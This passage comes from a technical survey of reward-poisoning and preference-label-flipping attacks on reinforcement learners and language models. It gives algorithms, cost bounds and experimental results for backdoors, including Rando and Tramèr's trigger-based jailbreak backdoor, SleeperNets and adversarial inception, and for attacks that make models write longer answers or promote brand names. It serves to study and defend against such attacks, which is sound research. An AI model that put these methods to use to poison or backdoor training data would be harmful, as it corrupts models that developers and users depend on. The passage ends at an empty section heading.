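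*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives an attack on UCB and the first lower bound on what such an attack must cost. The attack's cost matches the bound up to factors of $\log\log T$, which grow very slowly, so there is little room for a lower-cost attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can force any no-regret algorithm designed for rewards with no fixed pattern onto a target arm at sublinear cost. The attack works because the algorithm's guarantee applies to the rewards it receives, and the attacker alters those rewards so that the target arm is the best choice.

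### Several states

With several states, the penalty must also outweigh whatever the agent could earn after deviating. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the smallest penalties that make the target policy best by a margin $\epsilon$ while leaving the rewards for target actions unchanged. For a non-target action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is

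$$\Delta(s,a) = \max\left(Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a) - V^{\pi_\dagger}(s) + \frac{\epsilon}{\mu(s)},\ 0\right).$$

Here $V^{\pi_\dagger}(s)$ is the value of following the target policy from $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the agent would spend in $s$ if it always took action $a$ there and otherwise followed the target. The first two terms measure how much the agent would gain by deviating once, and the last term adds the margin.

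In the corridor, the target policy turns left into the wall at state 1 and goes right everywhere else. Bumping into the wall forever is worth 1.458 less than stepping right from state 1, so the attacker must subtract just over that amount from the reward for stepping right. Apart from the margin, it needs no other penalty, because going right is already best in the other states. The attacker could instead add just over 0.146 to the reward for each bump. That change is a tenth as large, but the attacker would have to make it almost every time the agent acts in state 1. If the agent made a million decisions there and stepped right in a thousand of them, the bonuses would total about 146,000 and the penalties about 1,460. An attacker with a tight limit on each change may therefore have to change rewards by far more in total.

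The cost stays sublinear as long as the learner deviates on a shrinking share of steps. This requires the agent to explore efficiently, because the attacker can't discourage an action in a state the agent hasn't reached. Q-learning with occasional random moves can explore extremely slowly.

Suppose each episode starts at state 4, next to the goal, and the agent already follows the target policy there and in the neighboring states. If it moves at random 10% of the time, it goes left on 5% of steps and right on the rest. To reach state 1, it must make three more moves to the left than to the right before it falls back to its starting point. This takes 8,040 steps on average, according to a recursion from Zhang and colleagues. With one more state in the corridor, it would take about 153,000. Each further state multiplies the time by about 19, so the time grows exponentially with the corridor's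 length.

### Watching the learner

A non-adaptive attacker changes the reward based only on the state, the action and the next state. An adaptive attacker also watches the agent's Q-table, so it can calculate exactly how a changed reward will affect the next update. The Fast Adaptive Attack, developed by Zhang and colleagues, uses this ability to steer the agent where the attacker wants it.

In the basic attack, the attacker changes a reward just enough to reverse the agent's preference between two actions. Suppose the corridor agent has learned the true values at state 1, which are 0.458 for right and 0.312 for left, and its learning rate is 0.9. The next time it steps right from state 1, the attacker lowers the reward by slightly more than $(0.458-0.312)/0.9 = 0.162$. After the update, the learned value for right is just below 0.312, so the agent prefers left.

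The Fast Adaptive Attack combines these reversals with a route through the environment:

1. The attacker lists the states whose actions it wants to control, starting with the one farthest from the agent's starting point.
2. It uses the basic move to teach the agent the shortest route to the first state on the list.
3. When the agent arrives, the attacker teaches it the target action there.
4. It then leads the agent to the next state, leaving the actions it has already taught in place, and repeats the process to the end of the list.

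In the corridor, the attacker first teaches the agent to go left from every state, which brings it to state 1. The attacker then reverses the agent's preference at state 2, and then at states 3 and 4. The order matters because an agent that had already learned to turn right at state 2 would turn back before reaching state 1.

Zhang and colleagues also bound how long this takes. Let $k$ be the number of states with a target action, $H$ the maximum length of an episode, and $q$ the probability of a random move. Let $D$ be the longest expected travel time between two states when the agent takes the best route but still sometimes moves at random. The expected number of steps is then at most

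$$\frac{k\,|S|\,|A|\,H}{1-q} + \frac{|A|}{1-q}\left(\frac{|A|}{q}\right)^{k} D .$$

The first term covers the time to teach the agent the routes, and the second covers the time to travel them. With two actions and $q=0.1$, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20. In grid-like environments whose episodes are not too long, the bound grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of that number. The attacker can therefore quickly control what the agent does in a few states of a large environment, but the bound gives little assurance that it can teach a complete policy quickly.

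The attacker also needs a per-step limit high enough to allow the change each reversal requires. In the corridor, the limit had to be 1, while a non-adaptive attack was certain to work with any limit above 0.132. In simulations, the Fast Adaptive Attack needed 30.4 steps on average with a limit of 1, and a non-adaptive attack needed 9,430 with a limit of 0.2, but the different limits make this comparison unfair. A fairer test gave both kinds of attack a limit of 2 in corridors of up to 12 states. As the corridor got longer, the number of steps grew roughly exponentially without access to the Q-table and linearly with it. This advantage disappeared when the limit fell to 0.1. Below a threshold smaller than 0.1, no attack can enforce the target policy in the long run.

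A fast attack can still require a large total change in reward. After the reversal at state 1, the agent's next bump would lower the entry for left from 0.312 to 0.194, and the agent would prefer right again. To prevent this, the attacker adds about 0.131 to the reward, and has to do the same at every later bump. The simple penalty leaves the reward unchanged when the agent obeys, so over a long run it would change the rewards less in total.

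### Unknown environments and learners

Watching a Q-table requires deep access to the training system. Rakhsha and colleagues instead consider an attacker who initially knows nothing about the environment or the algorithm, such as a dishonest seller trying to manipulate a shopping site's rankings. They assume that many agents learn the same task one after another, and that the attacker sees only their states, actions and rewards.

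The attacker uses the first agents to learn about the environment. It replaces each of their rewards with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip, so no action is better than any other. An agent can't be sure of that until it has tried every action many times, so a no-regret learner explores the whole environment. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and where each action leads. It uses these records to work out which environments are plausible, then calculates a penalty that would enforce the target policy in all of them and applies it to the remaining agents.

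Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the average cost is not much higher than that of the best attack with full knowledge. This average covers all the agents and includes a penalty for each step on which an agent departs from the target. The attacker replaces every reward during the scouting phase, which is conspicuous and adds heavily to the cost, so scouting is worthwhile only if enough agents follow. The proof also requires a finite environment in which every policy visits every state, which excludes a robot with continuously varying joint angles.

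### Deep reinforcement learning

For deep learners, researchers usually replace the no-regret guarantee with an assumption. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) assume that a good algorithm will soon choose nearly optimal actions most of the time in any environment whose rules stay fixed. Their attacker therefore designs a fixed set of false rewards and applies it throughout training, which they call an adversarial MDP attack (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment). The attacker wants the agent to perform as badly as possible, and knows neither the algorithm nor how the environment behaves.

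Xu and colleagues tested two main versions, both based on a randomly generated policy. In the action evasion attack, the attacker penalizes the agent for choosing actions close to those the random policy would choose. The agent learns to avoid these actions, even in states where one of them is best. In the action inducing attack, the attacker penalizes all actions except those close to the random policy's, so the agent learns to behave more or less at random. In both attacks, the attacker rarely penalizes the agent once it has adapted.

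The tests covered six learning algorithms and eight standard tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making simulated robots run. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has 600,000 training steps to learn to hop forward. A good policy earns about 4 points per step. The attacker could change a reward by up to 25 points, up to a total of 2,500 points per episode, and could alter only a limited number of steps. The table shows the average score over ten runs of the best policy that two common algorithms, SAC and TD3, found during training. For comparison, it includes an attacker who alters rewards at random moments.

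| Attack on Hopper | SAC, 1% of steps | SAC, 2% of steps | TD3, 1% of steps | TD3, 2% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 3,355 | 3,492 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| Action evasion | 2,220 | 55 | 159 | 23 |
| Action inducing | 2,224 | 2,901 | 963 | 1,501 |

Without an attack, scores were about 3,500. Action evasion almost completely prevented learning when the attacker could alter 2% of steps, but had little effect at 0.1%. The action inducing attack did less harm with the larger budget, probably because results varied a lot from run to run. The best attack differed between tasks, and some combinations of task and learning algorithm resisted both attacks, such as spacecraft landing with dueling DQN. These attackers altered few rewards, but each change could be six times the reward a good policy earns in a step.

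Xu and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of every reward, which would in principle make the worst policy the best. But the attacker has to keep changing rewards even after the agent has learned the wrong behavior, and an attacker who can change only 1% of steps soon reaches that limit. The agent still scored 3,157 with TD3 and 3,521 with SAC.

These attacks can't make an agent learn a policy of the attacker's choice. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with what they call the adaptive target attack. It doesn't watch the learner as Zhang's attack does. Instead, the penalty depends on how far the agent's action is from the target action:

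$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) - \Delta\, d\big(a,\pi_\dagger(s)\big).$$

The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, every non-target action has a distance of 1 and receives the full penalty. If actions vary continuously, such as the force of a motor, an action close to the target receives only a small penalty. With $\Delta = 10$, an action that misses the target by 5% of the maximum distance loses 0.5 points. The attacker needs only a copy of the target policy and enough computing power to run it.

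Suppose that with probability at least $1-p$, the agent's average distance from the best actions under the false rewards is at most $\delta$. Xu and Singh show that the expected total change over $T$ steps is at most $(\delta+p)\,T\Delta$. If $\delta+p$ is 0.01 and $\Delta$ is 10, the expected total change over a million steps is at most 100,000, or 0.1 per step. Unlike the bandit bounds, this one grows in proportion to training time unless $\delta$ and $p$ shrink. It also assumes that the agent can learn the target behavior under the false rewards, which nobody has proved for deep learners in general.

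Xu and Singh report that the attack kept agents close to various target policies with small budgets. Their tests included MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The journal version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025), describes the attack as universal, meaning it works against any efficient learning algorithm. The claim does not cover algorithms that fail to learn well under the false rewards.

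### Backdoors

A backdoor attack trains an agent to behave well until a particular signal, called a trigger, appears. During training, the attacker adds the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a camera image, to a few of the agent's observations. The attacker also changes the rewards so that the attacker's chosen action earns the highest reward whenever the trigger is present. The agent performs normally in ordinary tests, and the attacker can later activate the bad behavior by showing the agent the trigger.

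A fixed bonus for the target action may not be enough. If braking on a motorway reduces a driving agent's future reward by 50 points, a bonus of 1 won't make it learn to brake. SleeperNets, an attack published in 2024, adjusts the altered reward according to how much future reward is at stake. The target action can then yield more total reward than the alternatives even when its consequences are bad, but the necessary change may be far larger than any genuine reward.

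A system that rejects rewards outside their natural range can defeat attacks that depend on implausible rewards. Adversarial inception, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, gets around this defense by also interfering with actions. When the trigger appears during training, the agent's record shows the target action, but the environment carries out a better one. The agent credits the target action with the good results that follow, so the attacker doesn't need an implausible reward. The attacker does need to control which actions the environment carries out, so someone who can only submit false ratings can't use this method.

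## How few preference labels must an attacker flip?

An attacker can change a numerical reward by 0.15 or by 1.5, but can only flip a preference label or leave it alone, so the size of an attack on preference labels is a whole number of flips.

Suppose annotators compare the same two responses 100 times and the first wins 70. Each flip moves one win from the first response to the second, so 20 flips produce a tie and 21 reverse the majority. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the first response's fitted reward and the second's is the logarithm of the ratio of their wins, so 21 flips lower it from $\log(70/30) = 0.85$ to $\log(49/51) = -0.04$.

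Flipping just enough labels to create a majority may not give the attacker the policy it wants. In both RLHF and DPO, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e^{\text{lead}/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the original labels multiply the odds of the first response by about 4,800, and the 21 flips reduce that factor to 0.67. If the reference model was equally likely to give either response, the trained model gives the second 60% of the time. Four more flips raise this to 88%.

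### Flips that affect other prompts

A reward model computes rewards from features, numbers that describe a response, rather than storing a separate score for each response, so a label on one prompt also affects the rewards on others. Suppose a crude reward model has a single feature, length, and a response's reward is its length in hundreds of words multiplied by a weight $w$ learned in training. Suppose also that the response that won 70 of the 100 comparisons is 100 words shorter than its rival. The dataset contains another 20 comparisons on other prompts, in which one response is 400 words longer than the other, and annotators preferred the longer response in 10 of them.

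The sign of $w$ depends on a weighted vote, in which each comparison counts in proportion to the difference in length between its two responses. In the first group, the shorter response wins 70 to 30, a lead of 40, and the comparisons in the second group cancel out. A flip in the first group changes the lead by 2, but a flip in the second changes it by 8, so the attacker can reverse the result with 21 flips in the first group or only 6 in the second. After those 6 flips, the model ranks the longer response higher on every prompt, including the one with 100 comparisons, where the attacker changed nothing.

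### Finding a cheaper attack with the same effect

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of substitution into an optimization problem. Their attacker is an annotator who sees the labeled dataset and can flip labels but cannot change the prompts or responses. The attacker starts from an attack that works and looks for the smallest set of label flips that would produce the same reward model.

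The reward is a linear function of $n$ features, which come from the last layer of a language model, and the dataset has $N$ pairs. Let $\Delta\phi_i$ be the features of the first response in pair $i$ minus those of the second, and let $p_i$ be the share of annotators who prefer the first. Training finds the reward weights for which

$$\sum_i \Delta\phi_i\,(p_i - \hat p_i) = 0,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share that the reward model predicts. The labels enter this equation only through the sum $\sum_i \Delta\phi_i\, p_i$, so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. Write $\Phi$ for the matrix whose columns are the $\Delta\phi_i$, $p_O$ for the original shares and $p_A$ for the shares after the existing attack. The attacker then looks for the changes $\zeta$ that solve

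$$\min_\zeta \|\zeta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(p_A - p_O), \qquad -p_O \le \zeta \le 1 - p_O .$$

The first condition preserves the reward model, and the second keeps every share between 0 and 1. The problem is convex, and it is a linear program if the cost is the total change in the labels. In the length example, the solution would replace eight flips in the first group with two in the second.

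Kusaka and colleagues also bound the minimum cost. They first split the existing attack into a part that affects the reward model and a part that doesn't. The first part is $d = \Phi^\dagger\Phi(p_A - p_O)$, where $\Phi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Phi$. For the total-change measure, the minimum cost is at least

$$\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{\max_i |d_i|}.$$

For the eight flips in the length example, this bound is exactly 2, which the attacker can achieve.

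The upper bound comes from trying $d$ itself as the attack. If $p_O + d$ stays between 0 and 1 for every pair, the minimum cost is at most $\|d\|$. Otherwise the attacker blends $d$ with the original attack, using

$$(1-t)\,d + t\,(p_A - p_O), \qquad t = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \bar\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the furthest that any entry of $p_O + d$ goes outside the allowed range, and $\bar\alpha$ is the distance from the most extreme share in $p_A$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The upper bound is the lower of the blend's cost and the original attack's cost. When each pair has a single label, every share in $p_A$ is 0 or 1, so $\bar\alpha = 0$ and the blend is the original attack. The upper bound then equals the original attack's cost, although solving the linear program may still find an attack with a lower cost.

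The attacker benefits from a large dataset and a small number of features. To preserve the reward model, an attack must satisfy $n$ equations, one per feature, in $N$ unknowns, one per preference pair. If $N$ equals $n$ and the equations are independent, the only solution is the original attack. Each additional pair gives the attacker another way to rearrange the flips without affecting the reward model, while each additional independent feature adds an equation. Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features to an existing set never lowers the minimum cost of reaching the same target.

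### How much the attacker saves

The linear program can return fractional changes, such as 0.4 of a flip. To get usable labels, Kusaka and colleagues round each share to a value that the available number of annotations can produce. They call the whole procedure Poisoning Cost Minimization, and an attacker can apply it to the output of any label-flipping attack. Rounding does less damage in a large dataset. If the original shares are all 0 or 1, some optimal solution always has at most $n$ fractional changes, however many pairs there are.

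On synthetic data with random features, reductions in label flips appeared once the dataset had about five times as many pairs as features. With one annotation per pair and enough data, rounding shifted the reward model's predicted preferences about a tenth as much as the attack had.

The researchers then tested the procedure on three language models. They began with RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips labels to make a model write longer answers, and used it to flip 5% of the training labels. The table compares the models after DPO training with and without the cost reduction. Length increases are relative to a model trained on the original labels.

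| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Length increase, original attack | Length increase, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
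| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise steadily with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. There were no savings on a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than any of the models had features.

Making fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. In the last row, which has the largest reduction in flips, the attack lost half of the increase in length. The two drops for Llama on HH-RLHF are within the measurement error. The comparison also doesn't show how well RLHFPoison would do if it simply made 30% fewer flips, so some of the remaining effect may not depend on the careful choice of labels. The attack still needs thousands of flips on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, where the largest reduction is from about 8,040 flips to 5,600.

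### The constant effect of a flip

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) require whole label flips from the start. They study DPO for log-linear policies, which give a response $y$ to prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ but not the features $\phi$.

For such a policy, the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss is

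$$z_i = \beta\,\Delta\phi_i^\top(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is now the features of the winner minus those of the loser. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(z_i)$, and its gradient is $-\beta\,(1-\sigma(z_i))\,\Delta\phi_i$. After a flip, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-z_i)$, with gradient $\beta\,\sigma(z_i)\,\Delta\phi_i$. Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives

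$$\beta\,\sigma(z_i)\,\Delta\phi_i + \beta\,(1-\sigma(z_i))\,\Delta\phi_i = \beta\,\Delta\phi_i .$$

The original and flipped labels push the policy in opposite directions with weights that always add up to 1, so the effect of a flip does not depend on the policy's current parameters. If the policy assigns the original label a probability of 50%, each label has a weight of 0.5. If it assigns 95%, the original label has a weight of only 0.05 and the flipped label has 0.95. The attacker can therefore compute the effect of a flip before training begins.

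Let $v_i = \beta\,\Delta\phi_i$ be the shift from flipping pair $i$, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target parameters $\theta^\dagger$. Training will end at the target if the gradient there is zero, because the loss includes a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ that gives it a single minimum. The attacker therefore needs the smallest set of pairs whose shifts satisfy

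$$\sum_{i \in \text{flipped}} v_i = -g^\dagger .$$

This is a sparse selection problem, in which the attacker must choose a few vectors from a fixed collection so that they add up to a given vector. It resembles the linear program above, but each vector must be taken whole or not at all. This makes even deciding whether a solution exists NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. An exact solution is also unlikely for an arbitrary target, since the flips would have to match every coordinate at once. Yang and colleagues therefore allow an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in the gradient, and prove that the distance between the trained parameters and the target is then at most proportional to $\varepsilon$.

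### Two ways to choose the flips

The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A) searches for the minimum number of flips. If the attacker could use each vector any whole number of times, the possible sums would form a lattice, a regular grid of points, and there are standard methods for finding a grid point near a target. But nobody can flip a label three times over, or minus twice. BAL-A discourages such answers by minimizing

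$$\|Vz + g^\dagger\|^2 + M^2\|z\|^2$$

over whole-number vectors $z$, where $V$ has the $v_i$ as its columns and $M$ sets the size of the penalty. It rewrites the grid in terms of shorter, more nearly perpendicular vectors, rounds one coordinate at a time to reach a nearby point, and sets any remaining values outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.

Yang and colleagues prove two results about the best solution to this penalized problem. If $M$ is large enough, the solution uses no pair more than once in either direction. If $M$ is small enough, the solution is also an exact attack with the fewest flips. The second result requires every attack with too few flips to miss the target by enough that $\rho_k^2 > M^2(K^*-k)$ for every $k$ below $K^*$, where $K^*$ is the true minimum number of flips and $\rho_k$ is the distance by which the best attack with $k$ flips misses.

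The two requirements can conflict, because a large penalty can make it better to flip nothing than to carry out a successful attack. Checking the second requirement means searching through the smaller attacks, which is practical only for small datasets. BAL-A only approximates the best solution, and its worst-case error can grow exponentially with the number of pairs.

The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A) is for an attacker who can flip at most $K$ labels. It starts with the vector $-g^\dagger$ and picks the pair whose shift is most nearly parallel to it. It flips that pair's label, subtracts the shift from the vector, and repeats until the remainder is small or it has flipped $K$ labels.

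This works best when the shifts point in different directions. Their coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, so $\mu = 0$ means that all are perpendicular and $\mu = 1$ means that two lie along the same line. If an attack with $K^*$ flips exists, the allowed error is small enough, and

$$\mu < \frac{b}{(2K^*-1)\,B},$$

where $b$ and $B$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest shifts, BMP-A picks a correct pair at every step. For ten flips with shifts of equal length, $\mu$ must be below 0.053, a strict requirement for text features.

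### When $K$ flips cannot succeed

If every feature vector has length at most 1, a flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so an exact attack needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. Yang and colleagues give two sharper conditions, either of which rules out every attack with $K$ flips:

$$\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon > \sqrt{K}\,\|V\|_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad (\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

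In the first condition, $\|V\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $V$ can stretch a vector, and a choice of $K$ flips is a vector of length $\sqrt K$. The second condition comes from expanding the squared length of a sum of $K$ shifts into $K$ squared lengths, each at most $B^2$, and $K(K-1)$ inner products between different shifts, each at most $\mu B^2$.

Suppose every shift has length 1 and the attacker must cancel a gradient of length 6 exactly. If the shifts all pointed the same way, six flips could be enough. Under the second condition, the attacker needs at least seven flips when the coherence is 0.8 and at least twelve when it is 0.2. Varied data therefore raises the minimum number of flips, even though it makes BMP-A better at finding a sparse attack where one exists.

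These conditions apply to one target policy at a time, so a defender has to guess what the attacker wants or check every policy that would worry them. Failing both conditions doesn't mean that an attack exists. Passing one with $\varepsilon = 0$ rules out only attacks that produce exactly the target policy, so a defender worried about policies close to the target must choose a larger $\varepsilon$.

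### Tests with planted attacks

Yang and colleagues planted a solution in each experiment to make sure one existed. They chose some pairs at random, added up the shifts from flipping their labels, and used the sum as the attacker's target. The algorithm then had to find the chosen pairs.

On small synthetic problems with 20 pairs and five planted flips, BAL-A found nearly all the flips when $M$ was below about 0.68, the limit from the second theorem. These values worked even though the first theorem required an $M$ of at least 1.69, which meant no value could satisfy both theorems. On 200 synthetic pairs with a coherence of 0.197, BMP-A's guarantee covers at most three flips. It recovered up to three perfectly, and its performance declined only gradually as more were planted.

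The researchers also used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, representing each response with 768 features from DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights they left unchanged. On 50 pairs with seven planted flips, both algorithms recovered all seven, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in about 0.00014 seconds. When searching for ten planted flips among 401 pairs, BMP-A did better on a subset chosen for low coherence (0.263) than on a random subset with coherence of 0.807, where it picked more wrong pairs as its budget grew.

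Retraining on the 50 attacked pairs moved the policy 0.224 away from the one trained on clean labels, measured by the total difference in probabilities. Seven flips are 14% of the 50 labels. In the dataset's other runs, the policy from the recovered flips was within about 0.012 of the one from the planted flips. That 0.012 gap is a weak test because it hardly changed even at settings where BAL-A missed many of the planted flips. Because the researchers built each target from flips, the experiments test how well the algorithms search, not how many flips an attacker would need to produce a behavior chosen in advance.

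### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

An attacker who can contribute data can add new preference pairs instead of altering existing ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many added pairs are enough to teach a target policy. The paper assumes that rewards are linear, policies are log-linear, and the attacker can write two responses whose features differ by any vector it needs.

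If the attacker supplies the entire dataset, the only force against the attack is the penalty $\lambda$ that training places on large parameters. For a reward model with target weights $\omega$, the penalty pulls back along $\omega$ with strength $\lambda\|\omega\|^2$. Each added pair in which the winner leads by $x$ pushes the other way with strength $x/(1+e^x)$. This push never exceeds 0.278, because a pair has little effect on a model that already strongly favors its winner. About $\lambda\|\omega\|^2/0.278$ copies of one well-chosen pair are therefore enough. For DPO, the number is about $\lambda\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2/0.278$. Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for attacks that must match the target suitably closely.

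Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the target parameters are 10 away from the reference parameters. To match the target almost exactly under DPO, an attacker needs to add 360 pairs, rounding up. Under RLHF with the same features, reward weights of length $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ produce the same policy, and 4 added pairs are enough. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. But in this example, the whole difference comes from applying the same $\lambda$ to parameters on different scales. If the penalty on the reward weights were 100 times as large, the attacker would need about as many pairs for RLHF as for DPO.

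The comparison also weakens when the attacker adds to an existing dataset. The lower bound for DPO then falls by one for every pair already there, since those pairs might help the attacker. With 1,000 existing pairs, the bound in the example is below zero, so it is uninformative. The number of added pairs guaranteed to be enough grows in proportion to the existing dataset. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker needs to add pairs in proportion to the size of the original dataset, but the proof shows only that this many is enough, so a smaller attack might also succeed.

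### The gap to real language models

In a real language model, training changes the features as well as the weights applied to them. Yang and colleagues show that the effect of a flip then has the same form, with the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities in place of their features:

$$\beta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

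This shift depends on the current parameters, so it changes during training. An attacker could compute it at the target parameters and choose flips that make the gradient zero there. But a neural network's loss can have many points where the gradient is zero, and training may settle at a different one. In RLHF with a linear reward model, a flip shifts the reward model's gradient by a constant amount, but the policy still goes through a separate training stage.

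Features that change during training could also help the attacker. Kusaka and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the $n$ equations that preserve the reward model reduce to one, so the attacker can flip far fewer labels. They consider this case too pessimistic in practice, because training may not find the reward model the attacker intends. In their experiments, they trained every layer of the language models but planned the attack as if the initial features were fixed, and the models still wrote longer answers.

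Anyone can compute the initial features of a model whose weights are public, but an annotator working for a company with a private model cannot compute that model's features. The calculations also assume an offline attacker who has the complete dataset. Yang and colleagues note in their work on robust DPO that attackers can also manipulate preferences that arrive during training (online RLHF). A paid annotator who labels a few hundred pairs can flip only those, so they may need more flips than the minimum for the whole dataset, or may be unable to reach the target.

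## How much poisoned feedback has it taken to corrupt language models?

Successful attacks on real language models have used from about 200 to more than 16,000 poisoned examples. The number depends on how the developer trains the model, what the attacker wants it to do, and how strongly the clean data discourages that behavior.

### From the reward model to the language model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator trying to plant a backdoor in a chatbot, so that a secret trigger makes it answer requests it would normally refuse. The annotator writes harmful prompts that contain the trigger and marks the more harmful of two responses as better.

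The experiment used about 42,500 preference pairs that Anthropic had collected to teach models to avoid harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr added the trigger to randomly chosen prompts, flipped the labels on those pairs, and trained reward models based on Meta's Llama 2. Without poisoning, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, lowered this to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger, so the model scored the harmful response higher in most pairs. Poisoning 5% lowered it to 28%. On prompts without the trigger it stayed at about 74%, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

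Corrupting the language model took about ten times as many pairs. For the second stage of RLHF, Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The backdoor appeared in the finished model only when they poisoned about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 pairs. During that second stage, the model writes its own responses, which the malicious annotator can't control. A corrupted reward model can't reinforce harmful responses if the model never writes any. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some false labels because honest annotators often disagree.

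Poisoning 3% was enough when PPO ran for two epochs (passes through the prompts) instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5%. It was also enough when the attacker poisoned only prompts about a single harmful topic, but that backdoor had little effect on other topics. All the experiments favored the attacker by assuming that the developer used the same prompts in both stages, so the trigger also appeared during PPO, and that nobody checked the labels.

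Later training can also strengthen the poison's effect. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds preference pairs to a public dataset so that a model will mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative tone. The attack needs no trigger. The language model was an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5, and the reward model had 3 billion parameters. Instead of PPO, they used best-of-N training, in which the language model writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model learns to imitate it. They ran three rounds of this training.

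They tested six names in both tones on two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks. The attacker added 3,500 pairs to 349,000 (1%) on one dataset and 2,000 pairs to 44,000 (4.6%) on the other. An attack counted as successful if mentions in the intended tone became more frequent from round to round and appeared in at least 10% of the top-scoring responses by the end. Eighteen attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve positive attacks, at least 95% of the top-scoring responses ended up mentioning the name in the intended tone. An attack that strong would be easy to notice, because the model brings up the name even when the question has nothing to do with it. Negative attacks were less reliable, and five of the twelve never exceeded 3%.

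In both studies, the developer first trained the language model to imitate the preferred responses, including the poisoned ones. The results may have differed because this step taught the two models the attacker's behavior to different degrees. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that an attack succeeded whenever more than 5.3% of the model's responses already mentioned the name in the intended tone before best-of-N training began. The reward model could then pick out those responses, and each round made them more common. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, imitation alone did not produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts, so PPO had less of the behavior to reinforce.

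Poisoning the reward model also mattered. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned language model's responses, few of the top-ranked responses mentioned the name until most of the model's responses did. The attack is therefore much weaker if the attacker can poison only one of the two models.

### Longer answers

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presented an attack meant to make language models give longer answers, which raises costs because companies commonly charge for the models by the token. The attacker does not have to wait for a rare behavior to appear, because some responses are always longer than others. Kusaka and colleagues later carried out the same attack with fewer flips.

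Their attacker can see all 330,000 response pairs in the dataset and flip 5% of the labels, or about 16,500. It selects pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response and a clean reward model gives both responses similar safety scores, then flips those with the largest difference in length. After PPO training on the flipped labels, the average answer from LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, grew from 63 tokens to 86. Flipping the same number of labels at random among pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response gave an average of 74.

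The safety filter made the attack weaker but less noticeable. Without it, the average answer grew to 116 tokens and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 16.7%. With the filter, the harmful share was 9.9%. Wang and colleagues also flipped 5% of the labels to favor exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's responses rose from 1.7% to 76%. As in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, longer PPO training made the model more vulnerable.

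### Is DPO easier to poison than RLHF?

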